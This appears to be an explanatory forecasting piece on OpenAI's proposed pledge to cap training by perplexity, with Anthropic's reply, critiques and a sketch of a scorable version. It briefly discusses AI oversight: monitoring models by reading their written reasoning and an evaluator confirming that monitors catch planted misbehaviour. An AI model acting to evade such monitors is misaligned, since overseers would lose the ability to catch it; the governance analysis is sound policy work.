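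On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in control while companies continue to build smarter systems. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

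Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model's loss is an average over all *N* tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

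loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower scores mean better predictions.

This is a proposal for a pledge, and it lacks most of what a forecaster would need to score one.

| What a pledge needs | What OpenAI has proposed | What is missing |
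|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Every frontier lab should be willing to commit | Any agreement among them |
| A limit | Perplexity, with other measurements | The number |
| A condition for passing the limit | People can still monitor what models do | A test and a pass mark |
| A start date | None | The date |
| A checker | None | Someone independent, with access |
| A consequence | None | What happens to a company that crosses the limit |

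Pachocki came closest to giving a number for a limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. But Pachocki was predicting where new abilities will appear, and did not say that the first limit should be there. The passage also gives an example of a condition for passing a limit, which is having a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

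Even an agreed limit might not be equally strict for two companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss on a 1,000-word text, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. The second model's average loss per token is about 24% lower, so it would reach a shared limit first. Measuring loss per character on the same texts would solve this problem.

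Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Loss is measured before this second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

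Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap would miss. It looks at reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast as they did for the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and every company could keep the pledge while its models went on improving.

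Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, since there is no number to exceed. It would be less fair if companies agreed in advance on the conditions for changing a limit.

A version that someone could score might read as follows, with invented figures. From 1 July 2027, the company will not train a model whose loss per character on a fixed set of texts is below a stated value. It may go below that limit only after an evaluator it didn't choose confirms that the company's monitors catch 95% of planted misbehaviour. It will report each new model's loss to that evaluator within 30 days. The reporting duty would resemble Anthropic's risk reports, and the forecast probability that the company keeps it could start fairly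 high. The limit would be another promise to halt.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to count a published document as a change in conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic have now both published their loss curves, which helps anyone designing a limit, but it doesn't slow any training. Publishing a framework or a risk report, or signing a declaration, doesn't slow training either.

A forecast can overstate compliance by counting one promise several times. Outside testing appears in the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call and the White House agreement of September 2026. A company that lets evaluators in once can seem to have kept four promises, although it has made only one decision.

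Before the deadline, forecasters should also write down what would count as keeping the promise, and then not change it. Otherwise, if no alert channel exists in December 2027, they will be tempted to count a few emails between ministries as one.

The forecasts are not independent. Multiplying the central estimates for outside testing, incident alerts and risk reports gives a 25% chance that all three promises will be kept. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because one event, such as a serious incident or a new law, could make companies more likely to keep all three. Stronger competition between companies could also make several promises fail together.
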